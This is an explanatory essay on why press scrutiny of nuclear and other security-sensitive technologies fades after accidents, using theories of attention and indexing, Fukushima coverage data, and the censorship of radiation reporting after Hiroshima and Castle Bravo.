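# Press scrutiny of security-sensitive technologies after a major incident

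## How coverage of an accident fades, and how secrecy works on it

Press scrutiny is reporting that tests what officials or companies say about an event against other evidence, such as documents, measurements or witnesses. For example, a reporter scrutinizes a ministry's statement that a leak was harmless by comparing it with radiation readings instead of only passing it on. This difference matters a great deal for security-sensitive technologies, which are technologies a government may restrict information about because they bear on military power or attack. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. Nuclear power is a partial one, since it shares materials and know-how with weapons, and frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones) has become another.

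Reporters have investigated some accidents with these technologies for years, but stopped, or were stopped, within weeks of others. Coverage fades partly because readers tire of any story and editors move on, and partly because of secrecy, especially national-security framing. This framing presents a matter as one of national security, so that disclosure itself counts as a danger. A reporter who asks what went wrong at a plant then also has to consider whether publishing the answer would help an enemy. Ordinary fading is hard to tell from suppression because the two look alike on a chart of articles per week.

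### Two theories of why coverage falls

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, gave the best-known account of ordinary fading. His example was American concern about the environment, but he thought most major domestic problems went through the same "issue-attention cycle", nearly always in the same order:

1. Pre-problem. Something bad already exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when everyone is talking about them.
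2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events wake the public up, and along with the alarm comes confidence that society can fix the problem fairly soon.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a real fix takes a lot of money and also sacrifices by large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the subject out of their minds, some are bored. By now a newer problem is usually going through its own alarmed discovery.
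5. Post-problem. The issue sits in limbo, with occasional flare-ups. The agencies and programmes that governments created during the excitement mostly survive, so the issue keeps a higher average level of attention than it had before its discovery.

Only some problems go through this cycle. Downs wrote that they generally hurt a minority (usually under 15 percent of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and have no lasting excitement. A reactor accident fits this description well, because the people who lost their homes live in one region, everybody else uses the electricity, and there is not much to film once the fires are out. Coverage should therefore peak steeply and early, start to fall long before anyone has settled what happened, and then have small revivals, whether or not anybody is hiding anything.

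Peters and Hogwood (1985) pointed out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs had relied on his own impressions, and they tried to supply the missing measurements. They coded 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, mostly agencies opening, closing or replacing one another. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and in five of them, including defence and transportation, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. This is decent evidence that an issue never quite returns to obscurity, but it concerns government departments and applies only indirectly to newspapers. The agencies probably affect press coverage through their paperwork. An agency that outlives the excitement keeps producing audits and annual reports, and each of these can serve as a news peg, a fresh event or document that gives editors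 a reason to return to a known story.

*Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (Bennett, 1990) puts officials at the centre of its explanation, whereas they hardly figure in the cycle as causes of the fading. Its indexing hypothesis is that journalists at leading news organisations match the range of views in their news and editorials to the range in mainstream government debate. Reporters also quote critics outside government while powerful officials disagree in public, but stop quoting them when the officials stop disagreeing, even if nothing the critics were complaining about has changed.

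Bennett tested this on New York Times coverage, from January 1983 to mid-October 1986, of US funding for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Of the 889 opinions on the policy in news stories, 604 came from US government officials or bodies and only 139 from other Americans. In the spring of 1986 the White House ran a pressure campaign against vulnerable members of Congress. Congressional opposition collapsed, and its share of the opinions in the news fell from 19 percent to 5 percent. Opposition on the paper's opinion pages also dropped, to the bottom of its earlier range, although polls still showed that a stable majority of the public opposed the policy. Over 17 periods, the correlation between official opposition and opposition on the opinion pages was 0.63 on one measure and 0.76 on another.

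The design is weaker than those figures suggest. Bennett measured congressional opposition from the Times's reporting rather than the record of Congress, so both halves of the correlation come from one newspaper, and a change in its editors' interests could affect both. He also acknowledged that seventeen periods is a small sample. His anecdote about Tom Brokaw, then the anchor of NBC's evening news, may be as telling as the statistics. Bennett challenged him over the network's near-abandonment of El Salvador coverage after the 1984 election there, and Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

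For an accident, indexing predicts that scrutiny lasts about as long as officials disagree in public, for example when a regulator contradicts the operator or legislators hold hostile hearings. Bennett expected the pattern to be most consistent in a few fields, including military decisions and foreign affairs. He did not study secret technologies, but his argument extends to them easily. If only a few cleared officials know what happened, and the law forbids those with doubts to speak, the visible range of official opinion is narrow from the first day. Journalists who take their cue from officials will hear no dispute, even if no one censors the press.

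There are real objections to the indexing hypothesis. Zaller, who examined it in foreign-policy crises, notes that journalists often rally to the government's side but did not during the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, when they quickly began to describe the attacks as a failure of American policy. Bennett read the same episode as indexing, because more liberals turned on the war after Tet and the media followed. Correlations over several months cannot settle whether the journalists or the liberals turned first. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, on the Libya crisis, found that journalists seem to seek out foreign sources for opinions against the dominant policy, which lets them report dissent when Congress is silent. *Unamerican Views* compared how elite newspapers in the United States, Italy, France and Pakistan covered the attacks of 11 September 2001. It concludes that the hypothesis does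 not apply outside the American context, and that factors such as national interest and journalistic culture explain more in other countries. This is the most damaging objection for anyone interested in British, Soviet or Japanese accidents, for which indexing is only a hunch worth checking.

### What the counts show

Attention decay, the decline in the amount of coverage after an incident, is easy to measure. The best-studied case is the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which began on 11 March 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami.

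Perko, Turcanu and Gennen (2012), in *Media reporting and changes in public opinion after Fukushima nuclear accident*, followed two Belgian newspapers, Le Soir and De Standaard, for the first two months after the accident. They collected every article that matched the keywords "Fukushima" and "nuclear" and had two people code each one. Together the newspapers ran 69 articles in the first week, 55 in the second and 6 in the ninth, a fall of more than 90 percent while the plant was still in serious trouble. The range of subjects also shrank. Three of the six articles in the ninth week were about the future of nuclear energy, though that is too few to show a trend.

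The decline slows over a longer span. Hidaka, Endo and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the decline of public interest in the Great East Japan Earthquake*, searched ten years of readers' letters in Japan's three largest newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Asahi and the Mainichi. They found 4,809 letters that mentioned the 2011 disaster and, for comparison, 2,092 from the ten years after the Kobe earthquake of January 1995. Both series dropped fast and then flattened out, but the 2011 letters held up for the first two months, possibly because nobody in Japan yet knew how the accident would end. Coverage in the Belgian papers was already falling by then. Editors choose which letters to print, so a decline may reflect editors' boredom more than readers'. Hidaka and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not adjust for changes in circulation. They did not separate letters about the nuclear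 accident from letters about the earthquake either, so much of the flat tail may be due to the tsunami.

Distance from the damage also matters within Japan. *Mass Media Coverage on Climate Change Issues and Public Opinion in Japan* (Aoyagi, 2014) counted articles containing the phrase "the Great Earthquake" in national newspapers and in two local ones, the Kahoku Shimpo of Sendai and the Fukushima Minpo. The national papers fell from about 500 articles a day to 200 over the first months, while the local papers stayed near 100. After October 2011 the two groups were almost level. Local coverage was steadier but, by this count, no larger. The comparison is unfair to the local papers, because the earthquake had damaged their presses and left them short of paper, and their reporters had little need to write "the Great Earthquake" in a region where every story was about it.

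Aoyagi also recorded revivals in coverage. Some came with the anniversaries in March 2012 and March 2013. Another came in September 2013, when a European reporter asked Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, during Tokyo's bid for the Olympic Games, about contaminated water leaking from the plant. Abe answered that it would be completely safe. Senior figures at TEPCO, the company that owns the plant, and a former head of the US nuclear regulator publicly disagreed, and coverage of the water surged. Downs would call this a flare-up in the post-problem stage. It also looks a lot like indexing, since a foreign reporter's question opened a dispute among prominent people.

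None of these counts explains why one accident holds attention longer than another. Tsuchida and Kimura, in *Research Study on Typical Feature of the Media Coverage on Nuclear Accidents*, made an attempt, counting the characters that the Asahi printed per day about three Japanese accidents:

| Accident | Average per day, first week | What the operator did | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium leak at the Monju reactor, December 1995 | 4,500 | Concealed video of the leak | Longest of the three, on and off |
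| Fire and explosion at the Tokai reprocessing plant, March 1997 | 8,407 | Gave the authorities a false report | Long, but shorter than Monju |
| Earthquake damage at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station, July 2007 | 8,100 | Responded slowly, with no cover-up | Below 1,000 a day after the seventh week |

Of the three accidents, Monju received the least coverage in its first week but stayed in the news longest. Coverage was already shrinking when, in the third week, reporters uncovered the video and the leak became a scandal. Coverage of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa declined nearly as smoothly as Downs would predict, from 8,100 characters a day in the first week to 4,000 in the second and 2,300 in the third, apart from a rise to 3,800 a month after the earthquake, when the paper ran feature articles. Tsuchida and Kimura attribute the difference to concealment and false reports. That is plausible, but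 it rests on three accidents in one newspaper, and Monju then stayed shut for more than 14 years, which must have given the paper many other reasons to write about it. Still, the video is hard to reconcile with either Downs's or Bennett's theory, since both leave little room for reporters to revive a fading story by uncovering something.

### Volume and critical content

All of these figures measure how much newspapers printed, but the share of that coverage that was scrutiny can change independently. While the number of Belgian articles fell sharply, the share that reported conflict or disagreement varied between 20 and 41 percent, peaking in the seventh week, at the 25th anniversary of the Chernobyl disaster. Perko and colleagues classified only 1 percent of all the articles as being about who was to blame.

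Two newspapers can increase and reduce their coverage at the same times and still report different things. *A Comparison of Reporting in a Fukushima Local Paper and a National Paper* (Nakayama, Sato and Yasumura, 2017) tracked articles on internal radiation exposure in the Fukushima Minpo and the Asahi for a year after the accident. The counts rose and fell together, with surges in the summer and at the end of 2011. In the second surge, the Minpo mostly reported measurements, while the Asahi ran many articles in which experts stressed the danger. *Eight Years of Newspaper Reporting on the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Namatame and Harukawa) found that article counts fell in both the Asahi and the Yomiuri over that period, but the Asahi reported residents' worries while the Yomiuri reported the views of experts who called such worries unnecessary.

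Coverage is critical if reporters check claims against other evidence, however alarming or dull the result. A table of caesium readings that shows a ministry to be wrong is more critical than an article full of frightening quotations that may test nobody's account. Scrutiny can therefore be weak even when coverage is at its peak. *Media Coverage of Fukushima, Ten Years Later* describes Japanese media that played down the accident while it was happening, became more critical and independent for a short period, and relapsed after Abe's pro-nuclear government took office. If this is right, scrutiny was especially weak during some of the weeks when the most articles appeared.

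### How reporting stops

Reporting on an accident can stop for at least six reasons, one of which is lost interest. These reasons affect different people, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

- Classification: a government formally marks information as secret, with penalties for those who disclose it without authority, so reporters cannot get the documents and the people who understand them cannot explain.
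- Prior restraint: a legal order stops publication beforehand, as happened to an American magazine in 1979, whereas punishment comes afterwards.
- Denied access: officials or operators keep reporters away from the site, the staff or the briefings. This hits access reporting hardest, the kind of journalism that depends on officials or companies granting interviews, briefings or entry, because one hostile story can cost a reporter the next interview.
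- Punished sources: an employer or prosecutor makes an example of someone who talked, and colleagues who were thinking of talking decide against it.
- Pressure on employers: politicians, owners or rival media lean on a news organisation until it disciplines the reporter, breaks up the team or drops the subject.
- Lost interest: nobody forbids anything, but the audience is tired, no news peg turns up, and the editor gives the reporter something else to do.

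In practice, fading coverage and secrecy occur together. *The Manipulated "Half-Life of Memory"* (Nanasawa, 2015) collects examples from the four years after Fukushima. On 15 March 2011, the head of news at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, instructed all departments to stay out of the evacuation zone the government had drawn around the plant. Nanasawa's documentary crew ignored the instruction and got within 2.5 kilometres of the plant the next day. He also describes government influence over top appointments at NHK in 2014. He fears that a new secrets law would let officials withhold information about nuclear plants on security grounds and have reporters arrested for obtaining it "improperly", with the government deciding what that meant, but he reports no such arrests. Nanasawa worked for NHK and took part in some of what he describes, and he calls the essay a record of experience more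 than an academic study. It is good evidence of how the pressure felt to someone inside NHK, but weaker evidence of anyone's intentions.

Lost interest is the hardest of the six causes to identify, because the others can produce it. If the documents are classified, reporters have no new facts to justify another story, and a year later an editor can truthfully say that the story had gone stale. An article count will not show whether interest faded on its own or because of one of the other causes. Other evidence might, such as a written order, a reporter whose finished article never ran, or a file that proves to contain news once it is opened.

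Such evidence is scarce because suppression that fully succeeds produces no article, leak or lawsuit, and often leaves nothing for historians to find. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, with too many attempts that failed or came undone later, and too many from countries whose archives and courts are open enough to reveal them. Coverage of Monju lasted longer because reporters found the hidden video. Had they missed it, Monju would appear in the data as an accident that the papers covered modestly and then dropped, and it would count as evidence that honest operators get left alone. Because of this bias, cover-ups would appear to backfire even if most of them worked. Nanasawa makes a similar point about the testimony of Fukushima's plant manager, which the Asahi obtained and published in 2014. He suspects the document might never have come out if the scoop had come a little later,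 though nobody can check that.

A second bias works in the opposite direction. Court orders and dismissed reporters are more memorable than an editor's boredom, so collections of cases probably also exaggerate the share of reporting that ended by force. Known cases can show how coverage ends in a given way, sometimes in great detail, but they are a poor guide to how often it ends that way.

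## Radiation from nuclear weapons, censored in 1945 and debated in public from 1954

The United States government tried twice within nine years to keep the public from learning how radiation from its nuclear weapons injures people. The first attempt followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and mostly worked for a year. The second followed a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954 and failed within about two weeks, and the argument over fallout went on until 1963. The two attempts are easier to compare than most because the government and the subject were the same, and in both cases many of the patients were in Japanese hospitals.

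A nuclear explosion irradiates people in two ways. In the first seconds, the fireball gives off a brief burst of neutrons and gamma rays, which pass through walls and bodies. The explosion also leaves radioactive fragments of split atoms, which rise with the cloud, drift, and come down as fallout that can stay dangerous for years. A Geiger counter can detect fallout months later, but not the initial burst. The burst caused most of the radiation damage at Hiroshima, while fallout caused it in 1954, and American officials used this difference to their advantage.

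### William Laurence's two jobs

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In the spring of 1945 he began to plan its publicity, and he asked The New York Times for its science reporter, William Laurence, because he needed a writer who understood physics. Laurence had annoyed Groves by writing about atomic energy since 1939, and hiring him also stopped him from speculating in print.

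Laurence wrote 14 press releases before the bomb fell on Hiroshima, according to PBS's *Bombshell*, a documentary broadcast in January 2026, and newspapers ran them mostly word for word. He also wrote cover stories for the first test explosion, in New Mexico that July. In the mildest, an ammunition dump had blown up and nobody was hurt. Others left space for the names of the dead. When local papers asked about the flash in the sky, the press office gave them the mildest version, which they printed.

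In August Laurence flew in one of the planes that accompanied the Nagasaki bomber, and his account of the flight won a Pulitzer Prize. By September he was back at the Times and joined a press tour of the New Mexico test site, where Groves had Geiger counters brought out to show how low the readings were. Laurence's article of 12 September quoted Groves as saying that very few Japanese, if any, had died of radiation. Laurence added in his own words, in a passage read out in WNYC Studios' *Keeping Secrets*, that the Japanese had at first described symptoms that "did not ring true". The New Mexico readings showed that little fallout remained at one spot in the desert, but they were not evidence about radiation from the burst itself.

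Nobody is sure whether the Army or the Times paid Laurence's salary. Laurence claimed that the Army did, but Groves wrote in his memoir that Laurence stayed on the Times's payroll and the Army covered his expenses, according to Undark's *‘Atomic Bill’ and the Birth of the Bomb*. The Times later described Laurence as "a bold accumulator of outside pay from the government agencies he covered", as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *The conflict over conflicts of interest* (2021).

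His critics object to more than the money. The journalists Amy and David Goodman asked in 2004 for the Pulitzer to be revoked. *The Black Reporter Who Exposed a Lie about the Atom Bomb* (Broad, 2021) reports that Beverly Deepe Keever, a journalism professor, examined 132 Times articles on the Hiroshima bombing and found only one that mentioned radiation. Her figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's headlines of September 1945, two of which denied radiation outright, so her selection must have been narrow.

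The historian Alex Wellerstein makes the best defence of Laurence. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, and other experts had told Laurence that the blast or heat would kill anyone close enough to get a fatal dose of radiation before the radiation could, and a reporter can hardly know more than the best experts available to him. But some of the experts had changed their minds by then. In a memo of 1 September 1945, obtained by the National Security Archive, a research institute that gets government documents declassified, four scientists concluded that radiation had killed some victims days or weeks after the explosions. Groves had told reporters the day before that it had killed nobody. Laurence may never have seen the memo, because Groves let people know only what their own work required. Groves's staff also took Laurence off a plane minutes before it left for the bombed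 cities, so he never saw a patient. Laurence did have a conflict of interest, but the larger problem was that he got nearly everything he knew about radiation from the people he was writing for.

### Requests to American editors, orders to Japanese ones

American newspapers had followed a voluntary censorship code during the war, and officials tried to keep part of it in place. Within days of Laurence's article, the government asked editors to limit further reporting on the bomb's effects in the two cities and to submit articles to the War Department for review. It described this as a matter of "the highest national security", according to Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, an extract from Garrett Graff's oral history of the bomb. The request fell short of prior restraint because no legal order backed it and editors could refuse.

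It is unclear how much the request changed, because editors were already cutting such material. Leslie Nakashima, a Hawaiian-born reporter who had spent the war in Japan, went to Hiroshima in August to look for his mother. His dispatch for United Press, dated 27 August, described a city with no building intact, where people were still dying every day. The Times ran a short version on page four on 31 August. The makers of Bombshell, interviewed in Ploughshares' *‘Bombshell’ and the Battle for Truth*, say that the paper cut the passages on radiation and that underneath the story it printed Groves's dismissal of such reports as propaganda. The request to editors went out about two weeks later.

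Japanese editors could not refuse censorship. Douglas MacArthur, the general in charge of the occupation, issued his first directive on 10 September. The Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *SCAPIN-16* (1945) told the Japanese government to stop news that was untrue or disturbed public tranquillity, then promised "an absolute minimum of restrictions upon freedom of speech" in the next paragraph. The occupation suspended the Domei news agency for a day on 14 September, and then the Asahi newspaper for two days. Kazuo Yabui, a journalist at the Chugoku Shimbun, Hiroshima's regional daily, attributes the Asahi's suspension to five articles, some of which the censors took as criticism of the atomic bombing. Time's *The Press Code for the Japs*, a report from that autumn, attributes it to the paper's hint that the Americans publicised Japanese atrocities to distract from crimes by their own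 soldiers. Both explanations could be true, since five articles were at issue.

The occupation issued its press code on 19 September. The ten rules in the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *SCAPIN-33* (1945) first require news to "adhere strictly to the truth". They also ban "destructive criticism" of the occupying forces and anything that might cause resentment of them. The code does not mention the atomic bomb, so editors had to guess whether a true story about a dying child would break the rule against causing resentment.

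National newspapers and news agencies had to send two sets of proofs to the censors before printing. Most local papers sent in copies after publication and risked punishment. Yabui notes in *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, Chugoku Shimbun and the Press Code* that Japan's wartime censors had marked deletions with rows of crosses, which let readers see that something was missing. According to MITH's *Occupied Japan 1945*, an archive at the University of Maryland, the Americans forbade any reference to censorship and did not allow even an ellipsis where text had been cut, so papers had to close the gap. The system lasted until the end of October 1949.

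Yabui (2023), in *GHQ press code, imposed 78 years ago today, strictly controlled speech*, counted 97,225 articles in surviving issues of the Chugoku Shimbun, a local paper, from March 1946 to October 1949. The records list 74,126 of them as censored but only 94 as violations, so "censored" here can only mean that a censor examined the article. Of 1,505 articles about the atomic bombings, censors examined at least 679. They found one violation, an abbreviation of MacArthur's name in a report that Hiroshima's mayor wanted to ask for aid from abroad.

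These numbers could mean that the censors cared less about the bomb than people usually suppose, or that editors had learned what to leave out. Taketoshi Yamamoto, a specialist in occupation censorship, thinks that fear made newspapers censor themselves, which cannot be measured by counting printed articles. The survey also leaves out the first six months and the national papers, which faced the strictest controls. But the censors' manuals suggest that the rules on the bomb tightened late. The Chugoku Shimbun found no mention of the atomic bombings in the versions from May and September 1947. The version of 2 January 1948 required censors to keep out reporting on long-term effects, when newspapers had started to describe leukaemia among survivors. Censors examined 55 percent of the Chugoku Shimbun's articles on the bomb in 1946 and 84 percent in 1948.

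Confiscating evidence probably limited reporting on radiation more than censoring the news did. Janet Farrell Brodie's *The little-known history of secrecy and censorship in wake of atomic bombings* (The Conversation) describes how American officials seized Japanese doctors' case notes, biopsy slides, photographs and films and shipped them to the United States, where much of the material stayed classified for years. Most of the findings of four American investigating teams also stayed secret. In November 1945 the occupation authorities told Japanese researchers that they could not publish work on the bomb's effects. Articles about two doctors' studies still appeared in newspapers six months later, the Chugoku Shimbun (2023) found, but a reporter who wanted to challenge Groves had very little evidence to cite.

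### How four reporters got radiation sickness into print, or failed to

Wilfred Burchett and George Weller saw similar illness among survivors of the two bombings in the same week. Burchett, an Australian, took a train to Hiroshima, where doctors showed him patients who had survived the explosion unwounded but were now bleeding and losing their hair. London's Daily Express published his article on 5 September under the headline "The Atomic Plague". Weller, of the Chicago Daily News, slipped into Nagasaki on 6 September, defying MacArthur's ban, and found people dying in hospital corridors of a disease doctors could not treat.

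Weller then sent his dispatches to MacArthur's headquarters for approval, as the rules required. He later said he had meant to treat MacArthur as a gentleman. The censors held the stories, which were lost for decades. Burchett wrote for a British paper and worked outside the rules for American correspondents. Papers around the world reprinted his work, but according to PBS, none in the United States did.

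Burchett was right about the deaths but wrong about their cause, passing on a belief that poisonous gas was rising from radioactive soil. This claim was easy to rebut because anyone could test the soil with a Geiger counter. General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy, led a team to Hiroshima, and one of its scientists was surprised to hear him say at a briefing that their mission was to "prove there was no radioactivity". The Times reported that the team had found none in the ruins.

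Charles Loeb, a Black war correspondent whose articles went to Black-owned newspapers across the United States, was the journalist who correctly explained how radiation from the bomb had made people ill. Loeb had taken pre-medical courses at Howard University. He did not travel to Hiroshima with the other correspondents, and his article, printed in early October 1945, relied on Colonel Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief physician, who had examined victims for Farrell's team. Warren had been playing down radiation in his reports to Groves. Loeb left out the denials and reported Warren's medical judgement that one dose of gamma rays at the moment of the explosion had caused the illness. He also reported, accurately, that Warren had found no dangerous radioactivity on the ground.

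Military censors were removing descriptions of human suffering, and Loeb's article contained none. It read like a scientific paper and relied on the army's own expert, which must have made it hard to object to. But because the article was restrained and ran in newspapers that few white readers saw, no one was forced to respond. Broad found few if any reporters of the time who explained the radiation in such detail, but Loeb got no credit for it in his lifetime.

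In November 1945 Groves admitted to Congress that radiation from the explosions had killed people, and added that experts called it "a very pleasant way to die". In June 1946 the government's Strategic Bombing Survey reported that most medical investigators attributed up to a fifth of the deaths to radiation. Radiation sickness was therefore no longer an official secret when John Hersey published the most famous account of Hiroshima, though most Americans had never had to imagine what it was like.

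The New Yorker commissioned Hersey to write about what the bomb had done to people, since earlier coverage had been mostly about buildings. On his way to Japan in the spring of 1946, he worried that new atomic tests at Bikini Atoll would dominate the news and make the piece stale. William Shawn, his editor, cabled that the idea improved with time and that they should aim for the first anniversary. Hersey travelled part of the way on a US Navy destroyer, which suggests that the military was not trying to keep him out. He interviewed six survivors, then spent about a month writing in the United States, so he did not have to file through MacArthur's office. The 30,000-word article filled the whole issue of 31 August 1946, which sold out at once, and a radio network broadcast the full text.

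Officials responded with an article justifying the bombing, which Harper's magazine published in 1947 under the name of Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war. Groves, Harvard's president James Conant and others worked on it with him. The article argued that the bomb had spared both countries an even bloodier invasion. Many newspapers reprinted parts of it, and it helped shift the discussion from what the weapon did to bodies to whether Truman had been right to use it.

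### Castle Bravo and a fishing boat

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. The test, known as Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers had expected about 6 megatons. Because the bomb stood on a coral reef, the explosion threw up a huge amount of radioactive debris, much of which fell on inhabited islands. American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel, starting two days after the explosion. These figures are in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified papers on the test.

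The public knew only that there would be tests in the Pacific that year. In its first statement, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, called the test routine and reported no burns. In mid-March American news agencies carried a marine's letters describing the evacuation of badly burned islanders, and the commission flatly denied that anyone had been hurt. The denial might have been enough, but the marine was not the only witness.

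But the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, had been fishing about 90 miles from the explosion. Gritty white ash fell on the crew for two hours. The boat reached its home port of Yaizu on 14 March with the men's skin blistered and their hair coming out, and the Yomiuri newspaper soon broke the story that the crew had radiation sickness from an American nuclear test. Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026) tells how Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, took a radiation meter to the city's fish market, where part of the catch was already there. A normal fish gave 20 or 30 counts a minute, but many of these gave up to 2,000, and one reading was 60,000. Nishiwaki took the night train to Yaizu and measured the boat and the men. He wrote to the commission to ask which radioactive elements were in the ash so that doctors could treat the crew, but never got an answer.

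Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, gave a press conference in Washington on 31 March. What he and the American embassy in Tokyo told the public that spring can be checked against records collected by National Security Archive and Distillations:

| Official claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The boat must have entered the danger area around the test site (Strauss) | It was 14 miles outside. The Navy had drawn the area to keep enemy observers away, not for safety |
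| Caustic coral dust burned the men, not radioactivity (Strauss) | Tokyo doctors diagnosed acute radiation sickness. Later research put the dose at 290 roentgens; the limit for the commission's own staff was 3.9 |
| The crew's blood counts resembled those of American weathermen fit for duty (Strauss) | By May the commission's own medical division thought it unwise to assume that all the men would recover |
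| No fish were affected except the Lucky Dragon's catch (Strauss) | Japan had destroyed more than 400,000 pounds of tuna by the end of June |
| Radioactivity in the sea would be undetectable within 500 miles (embassy) | A Japanese research voyage found high concentrations thousands of miles from Bikini |

When reporters asked Strauss how powerful a hydrogen bomb could be, he replied, truthfully, that it could be large enough to "take out a city". This was the most damaging remark of the press conference. The reporters had come to ask about some burned fishermen, and his answer turned the story into one about the danger to New York.

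Officials kept trying to limit publicity. They asked Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission, to keep the May medical report quiet. In July, when a cannery on the American west coast found three radioactive tuna from Japan, the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. But the boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September after months of daily bulletins from the hospital, and the New York Times called him the first person killed by a hydrogen bomb. The exact cause of his death is still disputed, because he had liver disease that radiation may have made worse.

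### The security case for silence

One very good reason for American officials to keep quiet about the ash was that its chemistry revealed the bomb's design. Japanese scientists found uranium-237 in it and told the newspapers. That summer Nishiwaki took the data to Europe and showed them to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project during the war. Rotblat worked out that an ordinary atomic bomb had set off the hydrogen fuel and that neutrons from the fuel had then split a surrounding shell of uranium, which explained why the weapon produced so much fallout. He published his conclusions. The list of elements that the fishermen's doctors were asking for was therefore also information about a weapon, and such information was secret under American law from the moment it was created, as Restricted Data.

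Officials also cited the arms race. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, believed that the United States led the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and that a halt to testing would let Moscow catch up by cheating. They wrote in April 1954 that a moratorium would bring brief political gains and "far-reaching" military disadvantages. Publicity about burned fishermen led directly to calls for a moratorium, so on this view the publicity was itself a danger. Strauss even suspected that the Lucky Dragon was a Soviet spy ship and had the CIA investigate. The embassy asked Tokyo whether the crew listened to Communist radio stations, and the Foreign Ministry reported no Communist connections.

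The argument about design is sound, although Bravo's debris had spread around the world and the Soviet Union could presumably collect some for itself. But the argument covers very little of what officials withheld or denied. A Soviet weapons designer would have learned nothing from the boat's position, the condition of the men's skin or the number of tuna buried. Those facts threatened the test programme and relations with Japan.

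The official case for censorship in 1945 was similarly mixed. The methods of making the bomb were a real secret, but reporters did not need to know them to cover a hospital ward. Brodie lists other motives, including reassuring American troops who were about to land in Japan. Groves in particular wanted the public to see the bomb as a very big conventional explosive. Radiation invited comparison with poison gas, whose use an international treaty had banned in 1925.

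Even Laurence, who had written the government's press releases in 1945, was later accused of leaking. On 2 April 1954, the Times published his article on how the hydrogen bomb had become small enough for aircraft to carry. The commissioners agreed that the article was a serious disclosure of classified information and asked the FBI to investigate him. Laurence told Strauss that he had deduced everything from published material. The FBI declined to pursue him, and Undark quotes its view that earlier inquiries of this kind had been futile.

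### Did secrecy fail because the evidence was in a foreign port?

A strong explanation for the public debate in 1954 is that censors had no power over news of the Lucky Dragon. Japan's Foreign Ministry told the embassy that data on the ash had become public because the country had no atomic secrecy rules. Japanese doctors had the patients and Japanese scientists had the boat, and they gave visiting Americans only small samples of the ash. Until the occupation ended in April 1952, its authorities had banned research on the effects of the atomic bombs. If the boat had docked five years earlier, American officers could have confiscated the ash and delayed the Yomiuri's front page.

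Ash from the same explosion also fell on the Marshall Islanders, who lived under American administration. News of their burns came out through the marine's letters, but no local scientist with a Geiger counter could contradict the denial. On 20 April they petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. The United States replied that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on their health. Japan received $2 million in January 1955, while the islanders exposed to Bravo received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

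However, the evidence had also been abroad in 1945. Burchett published in a foreign newspaper beyond American control, yet Groves kept most Americans from believing such reports for two months, so foreign publication alone was not enough. By 1954 there were also patients and samples that the American government could not confiscate, and people who knew how to measure them and were free to publish. Nishiwaki had a measurement for each fish, whereas Burchett had only been able to describe what he saw.

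Woolley (2015), in *The Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test and Press Reaction*, compares American newspaper articles with government files and puts more weight on the scale of the disaster, which he thinks was too great to hide. The size of the explosion surely mattered, if only because a 6-megaton explosion might not have affected the boat. But in November 1952 the United States had exploded a device of about 10 megatons in the same island group. No fishermen came home sick from that test, and the commission got by with a vague announcement about thermonuclear research.

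The press can also lose a foreign source of information. The Americans pressed Japan throughout 1954 to relax its limit for radioactivity in fish, and at the end of December the Japanese government agreed, over the objections of most scientists. It announced that fish did not need to be checked under the new standard and told local authorities to stop monitoring. The fish market recovered, although the contamination continued. Reporters could no longer get a daily count of condemned tuna, so there was no need to censor the newspapers.

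### What kept fallout in the news until 1963

By then the subject had spread well beyond Japan. On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a standstill in testing, and the Eisenhower administration briefly considered one. India also questioned whether the United States had any right to test weapons in a trust territory. In October, Japan asked the United States to move its tests as far away as possible or make them smaller. American reporters could quote these official objections, much as they could quote dissent from foreign sources in the Libya crisis.

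Scientists outside government supplied most of the new facts. Rotblat's findings horrified the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who broadcast a warning on the BBC at Christmas 1954. Russell then gathered scientists behind the appeal now called the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein endorsed shortly before he died. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. These people had independent reputations and no security clearances to lose, so the commission could not easily dismiss them as hysterical or order them to be quiet.

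Under this pressure the commission published its own account of Bravo's fallout in February 1955, almost a year after the test. It identified iodine-131 and strontium-90 as the most hazardous components and assured Americans that testing posed little danger. The report made the controversy worse. It came out just as a new series of tests was starting in Nevada, so newspapers could connect the two isotopes it named with explosions at home.

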